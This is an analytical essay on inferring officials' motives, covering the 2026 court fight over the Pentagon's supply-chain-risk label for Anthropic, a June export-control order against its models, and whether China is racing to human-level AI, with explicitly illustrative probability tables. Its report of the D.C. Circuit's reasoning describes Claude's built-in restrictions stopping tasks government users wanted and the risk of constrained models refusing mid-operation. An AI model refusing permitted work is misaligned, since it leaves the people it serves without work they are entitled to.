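Unlike the jurors in Musk's suit, the judge in another 2026 AI case had to decide a question of motive. In August, US District Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the Trump administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that the national security reason officials gave appeared to be a pretext. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed much of the same conduct and accepted the official reason.

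### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Lin recounted the history in her ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

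That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and by January 2026 the disagreement was in the news. It then escalated within ten days:

- On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires.
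- On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.
- On 3 March, Hegseth formally made the designation.

The label is for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon had never applied it to an American company. Hegseth used two laws, and designations under them have to be challenged in different courts, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains. Lin heard the challenge to one designation and to the two announcements of 27 February, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court heard the challenge to the other designation.

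### How a court tests for a hidden motive

The First Amendment forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that

1. it had engaged in protected speech,
2. the government's actions would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and
3. the speech was a substantial motivating factor in those actions.

Once a plaintiff has shown all this, the burden shifts to the government to show that it *would* have done the same thing if the plaintiff had kept quiet, not just that it *could* have.

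Unlike someone picking the best explanation, a judge doesn't have to decide which motive explains the most, because speech can be a substantial factor alongside others. The judge asks instead what officials would have done without the speech. A scorer would have to ask the same kind of question to separate the main motive for a delayed launch from the minor ones. When the evidence is evenly balanced, someone judging a lab's motive should stay undecided, but a judge must rule against whichever side has the burden of proof.

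In March 2026, the government's lawyers argued that nothing would have happened to Anthropic if it had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) held that this argument missed the point. An event can have two necessary causes, as a fire needs both fuel and a spark. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism may both have been necessary for the punishment. The lawyers had to show that a company that refused quietly would have been treated the same way.

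Lin's August ruling also required a stronger finding than her March ruling. In March she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win, so that she could block the measures while the case continued. In August she granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, which requires a judge to find no genuine dispute over the important facts after reading the evidence in the way most favourable to the losing side.

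She also applied a test for pretext from administrative law, which the Supreme Court used in 2019 to reject the first Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. A court can strike down an agency's decision if the official explanation doesn't match the record of how the agency decided, without finding out the real reason. Showing a mismatch is much easier than identifying a hidden motive, just as it is easier to show that a witness is lying than to find out what happened.

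### The evidence Lin used

Writing at the time, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Lin gave a lot of weight to a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

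Hostile words alone do not prove retaliation. Lin distinguished Anthropic's case from a 2026 case in which another court upheld an executive order affecting government unions, even though the talking points issued with it contained hostile remarks. That court thought the president would have issued the order anyway. In Anthropic's case, the hostile language was in the orders themselves.

**What officials did.** If Hegseth thought that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, it is hard to see why he considered forcing the company to keep supplying the military. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. The measures also went far beyond the stated danger. In March, Lin pointed out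 that Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website. If the Pentagon was worried about its own operations, it could have stopped using Claude itself.

**Gaps in the official reasoning.** The government's whole rationale was a memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and there is no sign that he did.

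The government's reasons also changed. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's staff testified in writing that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. A week after repeating the warning to the court, Michael dropped it, and the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could do that. The only remaining difference was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, which they blamed on its questions and public statements.

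### Officials inferred motives too

Hegseth and Michael had themselves guessed at a hidden motive. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's "true objective" was to gain a veto over military operations, and called it "unmistakable". Michael took the company's insistence on two restrictions, and its criticism in the press, as signs that it might poison its own software.

Their evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto was thin. Michael wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon could phone them to request an exception to one of the restrictions. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. But nobody tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the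 Pentagon move to another supplier, which would be odd if he wanted a veto.

A wish for control would explain the restrictions, the questions and the publicity, so it was a "lovely" explanation in Lipton's sense. But a company that thought its product too unreliable to choose whom to kill would also refuse to sell it for that purpose and say so. Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" three days before he accused it of seeking a veto.

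### Which motives the evidence can separate

Lin mainly compared two motives, punishment and fear of sabotage. A third possibility is that Pentagon officials sincerely thought Anthropic's restrictions would interfere with military operations, and used the harshest tool they had to remove the restrictions.

Michael's friendly email would be very unlikely if he feared sabotage, but it is about as likely if he wanted the restrictions removed as if Hegseth wanted to punish Anthropic and then make a deal. The same is true of the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Government lawyers argued that officials would not have kept negotiating if they were really angry about speech. Lin replied that the record supported the opposite conclusion, because officials could punish the company in public while settling with it in private. Her reading is possible, but the continued negotiation alone does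 little to show whether officials wanted the restrictions removed or wanted to punish Anthropic.

The timing is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Lin stressed that the measures came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but that was also the day Hegseth's deadline ran out, and he had set it before the refusal. Better evidence is that nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supplier until the dispute was in the news, although the restrictions had been in place since the relationship began.

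This example uses invented numbers to show how much the inference depends on officials' words. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.2 that the motive was fear of sabotage, 0.5 that it was an objection to the restrictions and 0.3 that it was punishment. Suppose also that the email and the Defense Production Act threat together have a likelihood of 0.05 if the motive was fear of sabotage and 0.5 if it was either of the others. That evidence lowers the probability of fear of sabotage to 0.02 and raises the probability of an objection to the restrictions to 0.61 and of punishment to 0.37.

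Adding the complaints about rhetoric and the press, with likelihoods of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, raises punishment to 0.61 and lowers the objection to 0.38. But officials in a bitter contract dispute might complain about the other side's publicity just as often as officials who wanted revenge. If the likelihood for the objection to the restrictions is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.3, the objection stays ahead, at 0.62 to 0.37. Much of the disagreement about this case is about that one likelihood. Lin thought the angry language pointed to punishment for speech, partly because the private negotiations had been polite. The word "strong-arm", which both Trump and Hegseth used, could refer to public pressure, as she concluded, or to the contract terms.

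### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

In March, the administration's lawyers argued that the label came from Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of its models, not from its open disagreement (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). They repeated this in the summer and added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). If officials can't inspect a product, they have to rely more on their trust in its supplier. Lin answered that all AI models are opaque in this way, and that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it.

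Michael called the March ruling "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Thayer (2026) objected more specifically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

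The D.C. Circuit was more receptive. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, and the judges named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for it, in the order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprinted. On 25 September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports their main reasons:

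- Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted.
- The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was under way.
- The Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential, and not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

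Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models with too many constraints shutting down during operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This danger differs from sabotage, because a model can refuse a task at a bad moment without anyone at Anthropic wishing the military harm. Someone who feared such refusals would have good reason to keep negotiating, since removing the restrictions would reduce the danger. Michael's email therefore counts heavily against the reason in his own memo, but hardly at all against the one the appeals court emphasised.

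The two courts may both be right about the actions they reviewed. The case in Washington was narrower, and the broad bans that Trump and Hegseth announced on social media were the strongest evidence of a wish to punish. Officials could have excluded Claude from military systems because of the restrictions and added the broader bans out of anger. The judges also did not defer equally to the Pentagon. In April the D.C. Circuit had weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war. A court that defers to officials on national security will accept their stated motive on weaker evidence, so its acceptance is weaker evidence that the motive was real.

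Neither ruling is final. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the decision in Washington. After the August ruling, the government signalled that it would appeal again, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

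Commentators who had guessed in February that the administration was retaliating could cite Lin's ruling in their favor, and those who saw a contract dispute could cite Katsas's. Anyone scoring these guesses should wait for the appeals, and even then should give partial credit, because a higher court may decide the case on a point of law unrelated to motive. Lin also ruled without a trial, so nobody cross-examined Hegseth in front of her about his motives.

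### The June order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The department's export controls rest on a 2018 law that allows them for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so those are the official grounds for such an order. Like "some commercial reason", they cover too many possibilities for anyone to predict much from them.

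Some writers have read the administration's dealings with AI labs that summer differently. In June, Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary system under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal website Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. It cited the June action against Anthropic and a government request that led OpenAI to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. VandeHei's later report on the NSA also described something like a secret regulatory regime. These are claims about what the government's actions amounted to. Inferring the motive for the action against Anthropic requires the further assumption that officials wanted such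 a system and used Anthropic to establish it.

The Pentagon dispute suggests another explanation, that officials were punishing Anthropic again or putting pressure on it. Lin's March injunction, in force by then, blocked the earlier measures but allowed other lawful action, so anyone who still wanted to hurt the company would have needed a new measure. But White House officials had held friendly talks with Anthropic about Mythos only two months before.

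The order may also have been a mistake, for example if officials wrote it too broadly and took three weeks to fix it. With a catch-all, that makes five hypotheses about the main motive. The probabilities that follow are illustrative.

The priors depend on the comparison class, and at least three are reasonable:

- **Export-control orders in general.** Most of these probably reflect real security worries, such as keeping advanced chips from China's armed forces. Some are bargaining tools. In 2025 the department restricted sales of chip-design software to China and lifted the restrictions within weeks as part of a trade deal.
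- **The administration's earlier actions against Anthropic.** Lin found retaliation behind all three of the measures she reviewed. But they came from one dispute within one week, so they are closer to one case than to three, and the D.C. Circuit disagreed about a parallel measure.
- **Government interventions in AI releases in 2026.** These include the request to OpenAI and the models that the NSA privately rejected or pulled back.

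Two pieces of evidence can then adjust the priors. The government let the models return after 19 days, and it sought limits on a model from OpenAI, with which it had no feud. The table lists the prior and resulting posterior for each comparison class.

| Main motive | Likelihood of a quick return | Likelihood of limits on OpenAI too | Export-control orders | Actions against Anthropic | Interventions in AI releases |
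|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific security worry about the models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Control over AI releases | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.36 |
| Punishing or pressuring Anthropic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.55 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.03 |
| Mistake or overbroad order | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 0.05 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 → 0.07 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.14 |

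The last column uses only the quick return as evidence. The request to OpenAI is already one of the cases in the comparison class, so using it again would count it twice.

A wish for control over releases fits the two pieces of evidence best, since 0.3 × 0.7 is higher than the product for any other motive, but it is never clearly the most probable motive. Someone who starts from export-control orders should think a specific security worry is about three times as probable as control. Someone who starts from the administration's record with Anthropic should think control and punishment are about equally probable. Averaging those two sets of priors gives 0.44 for a security worry, 0.24 for control and 0.13 for punishment. The evidence is too weak to settle a disagreement about which past cases are similar.

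Some further observations would help:

- Test results dated before 12 June that showed a dangerous ability would favour a security worry.
- If officials had left rival models with the same abilities alone, punishment would become more probable.
- If every lab's top models later went through the same check, that would favour control.
- Messages between officials that mentioned the lawsuit or Amodei's public statements would favour punishment, as Michael's memo did in Lin's court.

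It would also matter whether Anthropic changed the models before restoring them. Suppose it changed nothing, and that this has a likelihood of 0.2 under a security worry, 0.4 under control, 0.7 under punishment, 0.8 under a mistake and 0.4 under the catch-all. With priors based on export-control orders, the probability of a security worry would fall from 0.61 to 0.37, and that of a mistake would rise to 0.27. With priors based on the earlier actions against Anthropic, the probability of punishment would rise from 0.32 to 0.45. Two careful people with different priors could therefore learn this fact and favour different explanations.

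People who disagree about the motive would agree much more about what will happen next. Suppose the probability that the government will hold back another company's top model within a year is 0.4 if the motive was a security worry, 0.8 if it was control, 0.1 if it was punishment or a mistake, and 0.2 otherwise. The three comparison classes then give forecasts of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.48, so people can still make a useful forecast without agreeing on the motive, as long as they don't commit to one explanation.

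The motive may stay hidden for some time. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. The refusal is weak evidence about the motive for the June order, because a government would want to hide either a dangerous ability or an embarrassing motive.

### Is China racing to build human-level AI?

Many American arguments about AI policy depend on a claim about another government's aims. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that China's leaders would make an all-out effort once they saw what was at stake. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered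 hardly any evidence that China was in such a race. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in 2025 that China was more interested in using existing AI.

People who think China is racing cite its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, its heavy state spending on chips, and the ambitions of its companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has said that human-level AI is his goal, and he attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping in February 2025. Sceptics cite the government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, whose headline targets are for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

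Several of these items fit both readings:

| Evidence | If the government is racing | If it mainly wants useful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | It needs computing power to train the strongest models | Factories and offices need chips to run AI, and US export controls make foreign supplies unreliable |
| Liang's goal and his meeting with Xi | The state backs his goal | Xi wants successful companies, whatever their founders hope for |
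| The Politburo's call in 2023 to value "通用人工智能" | The phrase means human-level AI | The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as chatbots |
| Companies giving away their models | It weakens American rivals | It spreads AI through the economy |

The adoption targets distinguish the two readings a little better, because a government can pursue widespread use without racing, but it can also do both. In 2025 Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the US was willing to sell. That would be strange if the officials expected the race to end within a year or two, but less so if they were preparing for a long one.

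The reply that the real project would be secret doesn't make the project more probable, and the same is true of any supposed cover-up. A few dozen researchers could work unnoticed, but the largest training runs need huge data centres, which satellites can photograph. American analysts learned from Iraq how risky it is to demand proof that a rival is *not* doing something, and that proof would be even harder to provide here.

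The most useful sign would be the government taking chips from many companies and provinces and giving them to one project. That would slow the spread of AI through the economy, so the government is much less likely to do it if its aim is wide use. Stopping companies from publishing their best models would be weaker evidence, since officials might do that to prevent misuse.

Acting on this inference can also change the facts it is about. If American officials conclude that China is racing and start a crash programme of their own, Chinese leaders will have a stronger reason to race. A later Chinese programme would then seem to confirm the Americans' guess, even if it had been wrong when they made it. To check the original guess, historians would need Chinese documents from before the American programme began.
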